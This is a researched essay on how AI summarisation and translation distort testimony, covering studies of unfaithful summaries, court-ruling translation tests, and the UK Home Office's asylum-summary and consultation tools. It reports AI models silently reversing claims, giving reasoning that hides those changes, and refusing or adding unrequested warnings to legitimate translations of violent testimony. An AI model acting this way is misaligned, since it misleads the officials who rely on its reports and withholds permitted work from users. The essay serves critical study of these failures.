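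Safety training seems to explain only part of this. Zahraei and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with and without safety examples. Leaving them out reduced the gap on misinformation and prejudice from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so about four-fifths of it remained. On plain facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0. These results suggest that a general preference for correct statements plays at least as large a role as safety training, which the researchers call a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics.

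Another of their tests fits that reading. It used a separate model that Tulu's developers had trained to score answers. In pairs of answers written from templates, this model scored the faithful answer higher 97.4% of the time on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but only 23.1% for false statements of plain fact, such as the one about the Sun. The result for safety topics is less certain, because a second test using real summaries showed no significant preference either way.

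Training can also shrink the gap. When the researchers repeated Tulu 3 8B's preference training with faithful summaries marked as the better answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't check whether the retrained model had become less safe in other ways.

### Asking for reasoning, or for faithfulness

Many systems ask a model to reason in writing before it answers, partly so that people can check what it is doing. In FaithConflict, reasoning in writing first widened the gap in 17 of the 22 models and narrowed it by 1 to 5 points in four versions of Tulu.

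Claude's gap hardly changed, but only because it reported both kinds of document much less faithfully. It reported just 10.3% of the conflicting documents faithfully, and 42.4% of the agreeable ones. Claude usually reasoned that a document was misinformation, then described it in the summary as a fabrication or a thought experiment, sometimes when the claim was true. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning often covered the study's methods or the document's structure and never mentioned the change, so a person checking the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

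Telling a model to report only what the document states, without adding its own knowledge or opinion, nearly solved the problem for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it made four of the 15 models tested this way less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim and added a separate note disagreeing with it. The instruction ruled out such notes, and Gemma went back to altering the claims. On prejudice, the share of its reports that were faithful fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. GPT-4o still occasionally reversed a claim under this instruction. In one case, the document said a study had confirmed the idea that nuclear radiation always kills immediately, and GPT-4o wrote that the study had refuted it.

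### Would this happen to testimony?

FaithConflict's documents are artificial, and their authoritative style makes a false claim unusually forceful. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 summaries. By the researchers' count, the models were still unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts when they didn't reason first, mostly because they hedged. Reasoning first made all seven models more faithful to the posts, although it usually made models less faithful to the artificial documents.

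That count is probably too high. The grading instructions treat "according to the document" as hedging, although it accurately attributes a claim. This matters less for the paired documents, because the same rule applies to both versions. The Reddit posts have no agreeable version to compare with, so "the post claims that" may count as a failure even when it is the natural way to report what a stranger wrote online. Using a model as the grader is a smaller worry. Five people also graded 100 summaries, and their majority judgment of whether each was faithful always matched the grader's, though all 100 came from one model.

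On the contested questions, the average gap was about zero, which is the most reassuring result for ordinary testimony. The researchers attribute this to models having no firm beliefs about these questions. A few of the claims don't fit that explanation well. One said that slavery gave enslaved people "food, shelter, and protection", and most models surely have a firm view on that. But a model has no prior view on whether a particular guard hit a particular man, or whether a tenant's boiler has leaked since Monday. Most private testimony is about facts like these, and a model has little reason to correct it.

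Some testimony conflicts with what models have learned. A patient may report a reaction that doctors consider impossible. A resident may tell a planning consultation that a hostel will bring crime because of who will live there. A villager may describe an attack that the government says never took place, or one that happened after the model's training data ends. FaithConflict contains no testimony and no translation, so the risk to these speakers is an inference. If the Reddit posts are a guide, the most likely change is a sceptical word, such as "claims" where the patient simply said what happened. A doctor who reads "the patient claims" may think a nurse had reasons to doubt the story.

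### Refusals and warnings in accounts of violence

A model may also alter testimony about violence that it does not take to be false, because its safety training discourages it from producing graphic or offensive text. There is direct evidence of this.

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court runs small language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five similar models on 100 passages from the court's published criminal rulings. They chose the most severe passages they could find, and 89% involved sexual content or minors, so the rates below are much higher than the court would see in everyday work.

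| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's results show that a model can translate rulings without refusing or commenting. The other models' results varied with the target language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German, so French-speaking staff could be refused a translation of a ruling that German-speaking staff received. The results were also partly random, since a request that failed once sometimes succeeded when repeated.

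Telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals. A longer prompt that explicitly allowed disturbing content reduced refusals less, but it did suppress warnings. Drawing attention to the content can even increase refusals. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused more requests to translate social media posts, up to 8% in some collections, when researchers gave it guidelines that included keeping the profanity.

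The heaviest losses came from interviews with survivors of firearm violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived such violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. The reason they gave most often was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. They almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even when the speaker was not using it as an insult. They also often refused passages about race and sex, which the interviews were meant to explore. Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure".

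These were very small models, and larger ones may refuse far less. In this study, runs with more refusals did not find noticeably fewer of the themes that human readers had identified, and the best runs found all 11. A researcher could therefore receive a list of themes that looks complete and not notice that the models had skipped much of what some of the men said.

Filters outside the model can also block a translation. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate a memoir that the Ottoman writer Osman Agha completed in 1724 about his 11 years of wartime captivity in Austria. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences remained untranslated because Google's safety system had flagged them. The flags for sexual content clustered around passages about Osman Agha's relationship with an Austrian noblewoman. Tekgürler compares translating harmful words to quoting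 them, and points out that a legal statement about an assault will contain such words.

Blocking is much rarer in ordinary text. In *MultiSlav* (2025), two older models returned nothing 0.55% and 0.12% of the time when translating general sentences. One of them translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but not into Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found fewer refusals of toxic text after training a model specifically to translate.

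Refusals are usually easy to recognize, but not always. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 responded to offensive text by asking for more context, which a user could mistake for an ordinary question. The developers of a safety filter, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), found a refusal in Swahili among Swahili translations. Their software had checked for refusals in English. If the same thing happened with a witness statement, someone who can't read Swahili could file the refusal as the translation.

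There is much less evidence on softening, where the model translates an account but makes it milder. Wuhrmann and colleagues abandoned an attempt to measure it because the three models they used as graders did not agree. *HaloGuard 1.0* required accurate translations of harmful requests and used a check to reject any that softened or sanitised the original. Its developers evidently considered softening a real risk, but the paper gives no rate for it. A model with no refusals or warnings, such as Qwen, could still be turning "raped" into "assaulted", and the Swiss results would not show it.

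### The case for correcting the source

Some readers need a correction. A parent who asks for a summary of the document about stomach sleeping may follow its advice, and a summary that repeats it without comment could contribute to a baby's death. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do. Their argument covers only requests to report what a source says, but a parent may want both a report and advice.

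With an open disclaimer, the parent learns what is in the document and that doctors advise the opposite. A silent reversal gives the parent safe advice but hides that the document is unreliable, so the parent may trust its next claim.

Silent correction is riskier still when the source is a person. Suppose a man tells a nurse that he has stopped taking insulin because cinnamon cured his diabetes. If the software's summary says that he "manages his diabetes with insulin and diet", that is medically sensible, and the doctor won't know he is in danger. The software could instead report what he said and add a separate note that cinnamon can't replace insulin, so that the doctor can act on his actual statement.

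Disclaimers can do harm in court. One of Gemma's summaries for the Swiss study opened with "This passage describes a horrific act of sexual abuse", and Wuhrmann and colleagues warn that staff may see such remarks as attempts to influence their view of a case. A note that a witness's account contradicts official reports could do more harm, since the witness may be disputing those reports. But a judge can question or disregard a note that is separate from the testimony, whereas the judge wouldn't know to question testimony that the model had changed.

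## Why can a small change in the record decide an asylum claim?

Asylum applicants often have no evidence of persecution except their own account, so an official has to decide whether to believe them. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as race, religion or political opinion. In the UK, the Home Office (the interior ministry) makes the first decision. Its staff hold a screening interview to collect basic details and then, months or years later, a long interview about what happened. The official who decides the claim may never have met the applicant.

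Officials test an account largely by comparing its versions. Good, an anthropologist who has written expert reports for asylum appeals, describes this process in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures* (2025). In most refusal letters, officials say the applicant's story isn't credible, either because it is inconsistent or because it conflicts with what is known about the country. An applicant who appeals typically faces an hour or two of cross-examination by a Home Office representative, who is mostly looking for more inconsistencies. By then there may be five versions of the story to compare: two interviews, a written statement, a medical report and the evidence given in court.

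Members of Sweden's Migration Board also looked for contradictions between accounts. This was their most common rule of thumb in a 2005 study cited in *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility. The rule has some logic, since someone who invents a story has to remember what they made up.

One discrepancy can decide a close claim. Under a 2022 law, applicants must first show that they probably have a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that would make them fear persecution, and that they do fear it. They then need to show only that the danger is reasonably likely. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, sets out these two stages.

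Suppose an official thinks an account is 55% likely to be true, then finds a discrepancy and assumes that liars produce such discrepancies twice as often as truthful people. The standard rule for updating a probability is:

new odds of truth = old odds × (chance of the discrepancy if true ÷ chance if invented)

The old odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Halving them gives 0.61, a probability of 38%. A single changed date has moved the account from just above the halfway mark to well below it. Officials don't do this calculation, but it shows that their reasoning depends on how much more often liars contradict themselves than truthful people do.

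### Truthful accounts also vary

In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), Herlihy, Scragg and Turner measured how often truthful people contradict themselves. They interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees twice, three to 32 weeks apart. Britain had admitted them through a UN programme for whole groups, so they had never needed to tell their stories to win permission to stay and had no obvious reason to invent anything.

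Each participant chose one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event and answered 15 set questions about each, such as when it happened. They also said whether each detail was central or peripheral to the experience. At the second interview, they answered the same questions. The researchers divided the number of changed or new details by the number of details in the first account.

Every participant's account changed. The average rate was 0.32, or about one discrepancy for every three details, and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. In the formula above, this makes the chance of at least one discrepancy in a true account close to 1. The chance can't be much higher for an invented account, so finding a discrepancy somewhere in a long account is hardly evidence of lying. The number or kind of discrepancies might still be informative, but the study had no comparison group of people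 telling invented stories.

Details that participants called peripheral changed more often than central ones. An official who asks about the colour of a uniform or the day of the week is therefore testing memory for the kind of detail that is more likely to change.

Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between interviews were associated with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70). People with milder symptoms showed no such pattern. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this result and warn that it could be a chance finding. If it holds, the people most traumatised by persecution are the most likely to be disbelieved, and delays in the asylum system increase that risk.

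One man said of the military police, "we were slapped around", and in a later interview said, "we were badly beaten". The researchers suggest his mood may have differed between the interviews. British guidance at the time listed "exaggerated accounts" among factors that may damage credibility, so an official could have held the second version against him.

The refugees spoke through an interpreter, and the discrepancy rate of 0.32 doesn't separate changes in what they remembered from changes in how the interpreter worded it. Some of the discrepancies may therefore have come from the interpreter.

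### One sentence, two interpreters

Suppose a Tamil speaker from Sri Lanka gives the same answer, word for word, at an asylum interview and at an appeal hearing two years later.

| | Asylum interview | Appeal hearing |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant says, in Tamil | "I reached Colombo in the month of Avani." | "I reached Colombo in the month of Avani." |
| The interpreter says, in English | "I reached Colombo in August." | "I reached Colombo in September." |

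The Tamil month of Avani runs from mid-August to mid-September, so one interpreter can reasonably translate it as August and another as September. To the Home Office's representative, who has only the English, the applicant seems to have changed the date. The applicant can't explain the difference because they don't know that two English versions exist.

At a hearing Good watched, the appellant said he had arrived on 21 September, and the representative pointed out that his interview said August. He agreed that it was August, then went back to September, and when asked to explain said, "Must have forgotten." Good thinks the Tamil calendar probably caused the confusion, but nobody in court mentioned it, including the man's own Tamil-speaking solicitor. Both English dates may have been wrong. If he meant the 21st of the Tamil month of Avani, and the month began on 17 August that year, he arrived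 on 6 September.

Words for relatives cause similar problems. Tamil has separate words for elder and younger brothers, which also cover some cousins, and no single word for "uncle". In one case, a 14-year-old boy describing events from when he was ten mentioned a relative, and the interpreter said "uncle". In its refusal letter, the Home Office held it against the boy that he couldn't say whether the man was on his mother's or his father's side, and concluded that the man was not his uncle but an agent who had helped him leave Sri Lanka. Whichever Tamil word the boy used would have shown how the man was related to him, but the English word "uncle" does not include that information.

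The everyday Tamil word for "leg" also means "foot", which matters when a doctor compares an applicant's account of torture with their scars. If a militarised police force arrested the applicant, one interpreter may say "the police" did it and another may say "the army".

The risk grows with the number of interpreters, and Good says that five or more often contribute to a single case. If each of five interpreters independently has a 90% chance of translating Avani as "August" and otherwise says "September", the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. An applicant who said Avani every time would then have about a 41% chance of a conflict in the record over that month alone.

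Officials also attribute other people's summaries to the applicant. A Tamil man whom Good calls KM described sexual violence by two soldiers in his witness statement, and a psychiatrist reported that he had been "repeatedly raped". In the refusal letter, officials read his statement as describing a single rape and treated the two documents as contradictory. What each soldier did is rape under English law but not under Sri Lankan law, which defines rape as a crime against women. The officials called the psychiatrist's report "your account", although KM hadn't written it and nobody had read it back to him. He eventually won his appeal. In his own reports, Good added a note taking responsibility for any discrepancy between his summary and what the applicant had said.

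Mistakes like these are hard to catch. Interpreters no longer routinely read the interview transcript back to the applicant, and hearings seldom include an independent person who knows both languages. Applicants or their lawyers can obtain the audio recording, but someone who knows the language has to listen to it to find a mistake. Machine translation can also create inconsistencies, as when a program changed a Pashto speaker's "I" to "we".

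### What UNHCR's auditors found

UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, published an audit of British asylum interviews in March 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British information service, reproduces the main findings in *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. The auditors noticed problems with the interpreting in half the interviews they observed. Some interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full, and some started their own exchanges with the applicant.

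If an interpreter summarises the applicant's answers, even an accurate transcript contains only the summary. An official who later compares the transcript with the applicant's full written statement will find facts that seem to be missing from the interview, and these can look like late additions.

The auditors also looked at how interviewers handled doubts in 60 interviews that they observed or reviewed. Nineteen interviews left the basis of the claim unclear, and 27 ended with a question about credibility unresolved. In 17 of those 27, officials decided the claim without another interview. Officials refused some applicants because of doubts that nobody had raised with them. A question such as "Which calendar are you using?" could clear up the confusion over Avani in seconds, but only if the interviewer asks it during the interview.

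Sixty interviews are too few to give precise national rates, and poor questioning probably explains many of the failures. UNHCR thought these failures led officials to refuse some people who need protection and accept others who don't qualify. The Home Office accepted seven of UNHCR's ten recommendations in full and three in part, including the one on training for interpreters.

### The Home Office's summarising tool

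Since April 2026, an AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has added another version of the applicant's story. It condenses the English transcript of the long interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official deciding the claim. The Home Office has said publicly only that the tool uses a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available.

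A summary can create a discrepancy, just as an interpreter can. At KM's interview, an official asked when soldiers had arrested him, and he answered, "I think it was May or June". If the tool wrote "arrested in May" and his lawyer's statement said June, he would appear to have contradicted himself. This example is hypothetical because the Home Office hasn't published examples of the tool's mistakes, but other models often remove this kind of hedge.

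Summaries could also make different applicants sound alike, as the rewritten personal stories did. This would matter most where officials compare applicants with one another, as in the Netherlands, which uses a system called Casematcher to compare new claims with earlier ones. According to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for survivors of torture, and its academic collaborators warn that a story may look invented if it is too similar to earlier ones, or unlikely if it is too different.

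The Home Office tested its tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024. Some officials received summaries, and a smaller comparison group worked without them. The table gives the main results from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a transcript | 23 minutes less (32%) | Officials' own logs for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
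| Summaries removed as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% | Specialists' review of every summary |
| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | Apparently 6 of 26 survey replies |
| Users who felt they got the right amount of information | 42% | Apparently 11 of 26 |
| Users who would keep using the tool | 65% | Apparently 17 of 26 |
| Decision quality | Similar with and without the tool | Checks on a sample of decisions, size not given |

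The counts of survey replies are inferred from the percentages. Only 43% of the invited officials answered that survey, so the figures for users' opinions are rough. The Home Office left out the six replies to a second survey.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these references out of the pilot to keep the software simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm.

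### What the pilot's safety check hid

Specialists removed the faulty summaries before officials could use them, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The comparison of decision quality therefore covers only summaries that a specialist had approved. It suggests that officials with a checked summary decide about as well as officials with none. The pilot did not test how well officials decide with a faulty summary.

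If the 9% rate held in everyday use, 10,000 interviews would produce 900 summaries with errors or missing information. The tool would also save officials 23 minutes per interview, or about 3,800 hours in total, which is a little over four hours for every faulty summary.

Nine hundred faulty summaries would lead to fewer than 900 wrong decisions, because some faults would concern details that made no difference, some officials would notice them, and in many cases other evidence would settle the claim. But a serious mistake would harm the applicant, who could be returned to the country they fled, while the Home Office benefits from the time saved.

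Checking every summary in everyday use would probably take more time than the tool saves. The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the usual time, so officials without the tool spent about 72 minutes on a transcript. A specialist would have to read the transcript as well to find what a summary left out. Even if that took only half as long, the 36 minutes of checking would exceed the 23 minutes saved. The pilot's figure for time saved doesn't include the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

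### Does a human decision solve the problem?

The government's main defence is that officials decide claims and the tool only helps them. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* on 20 April that specialists had reviewed every pilot summary and that the Cabinet Office's evaluation team had agreed the methods. In another answer on 28 April, the day after the tool went live, Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. According to Norris, the Home Office was still setting out how it would collect feedback on errors.

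In the legal opinion, the barristers argue that the promised time saving undermines this defence. They find it hard to see how the tool saves time if officials must read the whole transcript to confirm the summary, so they suspect that officials rely on the summary instead.

The pilot doesn't support that as clearly as they suggest. By the same arithmetic, officials with summaries still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, enough time for a quick reader to read 50 pages. Several said the summary refreshed their memory. Someone who had conducted the interview months earlier could save time that way without skipping anything, and might notice if the summary was wrong, but an official who never met the applicant would have no memory of the interview to check it against.

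Even an official who reads the whole transcript may not check the summary against it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that officials don't have to. An official may read the summary first, form a view of the case and then read 50 pages quickly with that view in mind. The barristers cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. None of the 11 officials the Home Office interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

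Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. Staff told UNHCR's auditors that they felt speed came before quality, and the tool is meant to make decisions faster.

The barristers also criticise how the Home Office measured decision quality. They believe it compared how many claims succeeded with and without the tool. The Home Office's wording suggests that reviewers judged whether each decision was sound, which would be more useful. The barristers propose counting how often the summaries kept or lost facts that mattered to the claim, which is a better measure than either.

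### Can applicants correct a summary they never see?

Applicants can obtain the transcript of their interview and ask for corrections, but they can't do this with the AI summary because the Home Office doesn't show it to them or tell them it exists (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*).

The barristers consider this probably unlawful. In a passage that EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes, they say that fairness gives applicants a right to know that AI is being used, to know how, and to receive the summary. Nobody is better placed than the applicant to spot a mistake in it. They make several other arguments:

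- An official who relies on a summary that omits something relevant has failed to consider all the evidence, as the law requires.
- A decision that rests on an error in the summary may be invalid because it is based on a mistake of fact.
- Data protection law requires personal information to be accurate, and applicants can't correct information they can't see.
- The Home Office has a duty to find out how accurate the tool is and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

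They also ask why the tool has to write new text at all. Software that listed the transcript paragraphs that mention torture, for example, would save the official some searching without changing the applicant's words, or at least the interpreter's.

The opinion is an argument commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling. A judge might decide that access to the transcript and recording protects applicants well enough, since they can use these to challenge a mistake on appeal. That works if the refusal letter repeats the mistake. For example, if the letter says that KM was arrested in May, his lawyer can point to "May or June" in the transcript. It works much less well when the summary omits something and the official overlooks it, because the letter may not show what is missing.

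It is also unclear whether the tool serves some nationalities worse than others. In the pilot, outcomes for the most common nationality didn't differ significantly with and without the tool, but the Home Office acknowledged that it had too few cases to test every group. The department says it completed an assessment of the tool's effect on equality, but Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the department refused to release the assessment to Foxglove, another campaign group, which wants the rollout halted.

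### Results since the rollout

Early checks of live cases found more faults than the pilot did. Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment and 30 of 56 failed at a second stage.

Open Rights Group calculates a failure rate of 15% from the second result by dividing the 30 failures by all 203 summaries. This is right if the specialists re-examined only the doubtful summaries and passed all the others. If they picked the 56 they re-examined at random, the rate would be 54%. It is unclear how they chose the 56 or what counted as a failure, so neither rate can be compared exactly with the pilot's 9%.

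The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain about 18 failures, and even 30 would be unusual. The specialists may have used a stricter standard than in the pilot, or chosen harder cases. If the rate is between 15% and 22%, 10,000 interviews would produce 1,500 to 2,200 faulty summaries, rather than the 900 expected at 9%.

Campaigners have emphasised that the 203 summaries were only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate may be too high, since the legal opinion puts the whole queue for a first decision at 62,171 in September 2025. The small share matters less than it seems for measuring the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative for 70,000 cases as for 7,000. But it matters a great deal to individual applicants, because in the pilot a specialist would have caught a faulty summary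 before an official saw it, and now that almost never happens.

The overall figures don't show the expected gain in speed either. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy changes or harder cases could explain this, so it doesn't show that the tool slowed decisions down. The tool saves 23 minutes of reading, which may make little difference to a process that takes months.

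Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit, but says none is planned. An inspection is possible. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the independent inspector of borders and immigration asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector wouldn't confirm which topics the office was considering.

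The Home Office repeated to WIRED that trained officials make the decisions, and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. Those evaluations can show whether faulty summaries change decisions only if they include the cases the pilot removed.

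## What is lost when AI condenses feedback from many people?

The Home Office's tool condenses one interview at a time, so an official who doubts a summary can open the transcript. Public bodies and AI companies also use language models to condense comments from thousands of people into a single report. A reader can't confirm or refute a line such as "38% of residents mentioned cost" by checking a single comment, and residents can't tell from that line whether the system counted them.

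To pool feedback, an AI system usually sorts comments into groups, gives each group a name (a theme) and counts the comments in it. The table shows how this could go wrong for a council that asks passengers about a new tram line.

| Error | What a passenger wrote | What the council reads |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong group | "The doors are fast. Too fast for my mother." | One more comment praising the tram's speed |
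| Vague name | "The doors closed on my arm." | One more comment about "boarding experience" |
| Lost condition | "I support a longer line only if you fix the doors." | One more supporter of a longer line |
| Lost intensity | "I am never getting on that tram again." | One more comment expressing "some dissatisfaction" |

Rare reports can disappear. If 20 of 1,000 passenger comments (2%) say that a tram's doors closed on someone, a summary that keeps only themes found in more than 5% of comments will leave them out. The cut-off is a reasonable way to find out what most passengers care about, but a bad way to find faults, because the number of people who mention a danger is a poor measure of how serious it is. An engineer might take the tram out of service after one trapped arm.

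A more common problem can also disappear if the system splits it into several themes. Suppose 60 people complain about the doors, and the system creates separate themes for doors that close too fast, doors that don't reopen and doors with no alarm. With 20 comments each, all three themes fall below the cut-off, although together they make up 6% of the comments.

A summary that leaves out people's conditions can make a policy look more popular than it is. If 600 of the 1,000 passengers support a longer line, but 400 of those 600 support it only if the council fixes the doors first, a count of supporters gives 60%, even though only 20% support a longer line with the doors as they are.

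### Tests against human readers

An early government trial tested a simpler task, summarising individual submissions. Amazon Web Services ran it in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. According to Asia Financial, the model Llama 2 70B and ten ASIC staff were given the same task of summarising five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The instructions were to focus on references to ASIC and explain them. Riotact (2024) reported that reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphasis in some summaries, which turned out to be the model's.

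That result is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 is several generations old, five submissions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the team had little time to tune the model, as iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* notes. ASIC expected later models to do better.

The UK government's Consult tool pools comments. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded.

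Consult generated a long list of themes for each question from all the responses, then condensed it. Four officials revised the shorter list over several rounds. A language model then assigned themes to each response, and six officials split the responses among themselves and corrected the assignments.

To compare Consult's themes with the officials' corrected versions, the evaluators calculated an F1 score for each response:

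F1 = 2 × themes in both lists ÷ (themes in Consult's list + themes in the official's list)

If Consult assigned themes A and B and the official had A, B and C, the F1 score would be 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.8. The average was 0.76, and officials left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had an average F1 score of 0.81 and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

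Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differs from a person about as much as two people differ from each other. But the Scottish figures probably make Consult look better than it is, because the officials saw its answer before giving their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. Someone who starts from a plausible set of ticked boxes may keep a theme they would never have chosen, or overlook one that is missing.

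An average F1 score also falls very little when a tool drops a rare theme. A tool that dropped the door fault from all 20 tram comments and handled the other 980 perfectly would still score at least 0.98.

When officials corrected Consult's labels, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so omissions were the more common error. Consult used the label "Other", for responses that gave a reason outside the list, 47 times, while the officials' corrected version used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded no reason where the official saw one.

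Not all of those additions reflect a missing theme, because officials sometimes used "Other" for negative comments or overlooked a theme that was already on the list. When they reviewed the responses, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of them. Much of the loss therefore happened when Consult and the officials shortened the list, before the model assigned any themes. The officials said they should have changed Consult's themes less.

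Consult kept some rare themes, and the smallest theme on one question had only six responses by its count. Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than exact counts, and they found that themes moved by about one place on average after correction. But four of the six questions had a theme that moved four or five places. On the question they chose as an illustration, they say that the top three themes "remain unchanged". The same three themes did stay on top, but their order changed. Consult put theme A ahead of theme B by 318 responses to 277, while the corrected counts put B ahead by 329 to 250.

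The UK government says officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. The Scottish officials wanted some human checking, but hoped to check only a sample of the responses in future. If they do, most errors like those 1,671 omissions will stay in the results, unless checking the sample leads someone to correct the rest.

### Do summaries neglect minority opinions?

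*Consult Evaluation* measured agreement about themes but did not measure whose views the tool missed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined this. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States. They also asked each person whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. Eighteen models summarised the opinions, and a program scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

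All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The program was trained on people's ratings on a five-point scale, where a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point.

The researchers also identified unusual opinions automatically, by picking those whose content was furthest from their neighbours'. One such opinion was that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well than the rest, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the result.

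The people who thought they were in a minority barely overlapped with the people whose reasons were actually unusual. The first group often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. The second group often didn't realise their reasons were unusual. A system that protects only one of these groups will miss most of the other.

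The scoring program is the weakest part of the study. To train it, the researchers had 4,500 people each write an opinion and then rate a summary, but its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48. It did much better than general-purpose language models, but it may give hesitant or oddly argued opinions low scores even when a summary covers them, and the random groups can't rule that out. A short summary also has to give common views more room, so some gap is unavoidable. Leaving out a minority view altogether is more serious, and an average score doesn't show how often that happened.

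In American rulemaking, one unusual comment can matter a great deal. Federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules, and courts have interpreted the law as requiring agencies to respond to the significant ones. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million of these comments in *DOCKET*. They used a language model to compare comments with the final rules and found that agencies had adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8% of comments matched to revised provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. A summary that only counted themes would leave out that wording.

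At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues asked models to give their own feedback on proposed rules, though they didn't test AI summaries of people's comments. The models were less specific than people and rarely drew on lived experience. For most models, agreement was highest with government commenters, at up to 68% of their claims, and lowest with labour unions, at as little as 26%. An agency that used a model to predict public reaction could therefore badly underestimate union objections. Some members of the public also use models to draft their comments, so the wording may have changed before an agency receives it, as with the AI-written peer reviews.

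### Would people read the comments instead?

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Reading 100,000 responses at one minute each would take one person about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Departments spend heavily on staff or contractors to read them, and the work delays policy. Where nobody has time to do it, most comments may realistically go unread without a summary, even an imperfect one.

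Human analysts usually lose information too. Makinson and colleagues explain that a team normally draws up its themes from a subset of responses, then applies them to the rest. If the council's staff read 100 of the 1,000 tram comments, they would see two of the 20 door reports on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing none. Consult draws its themes from every response, so it could find a rare problem that a sample misses, if the theme survives when the list is shortened.

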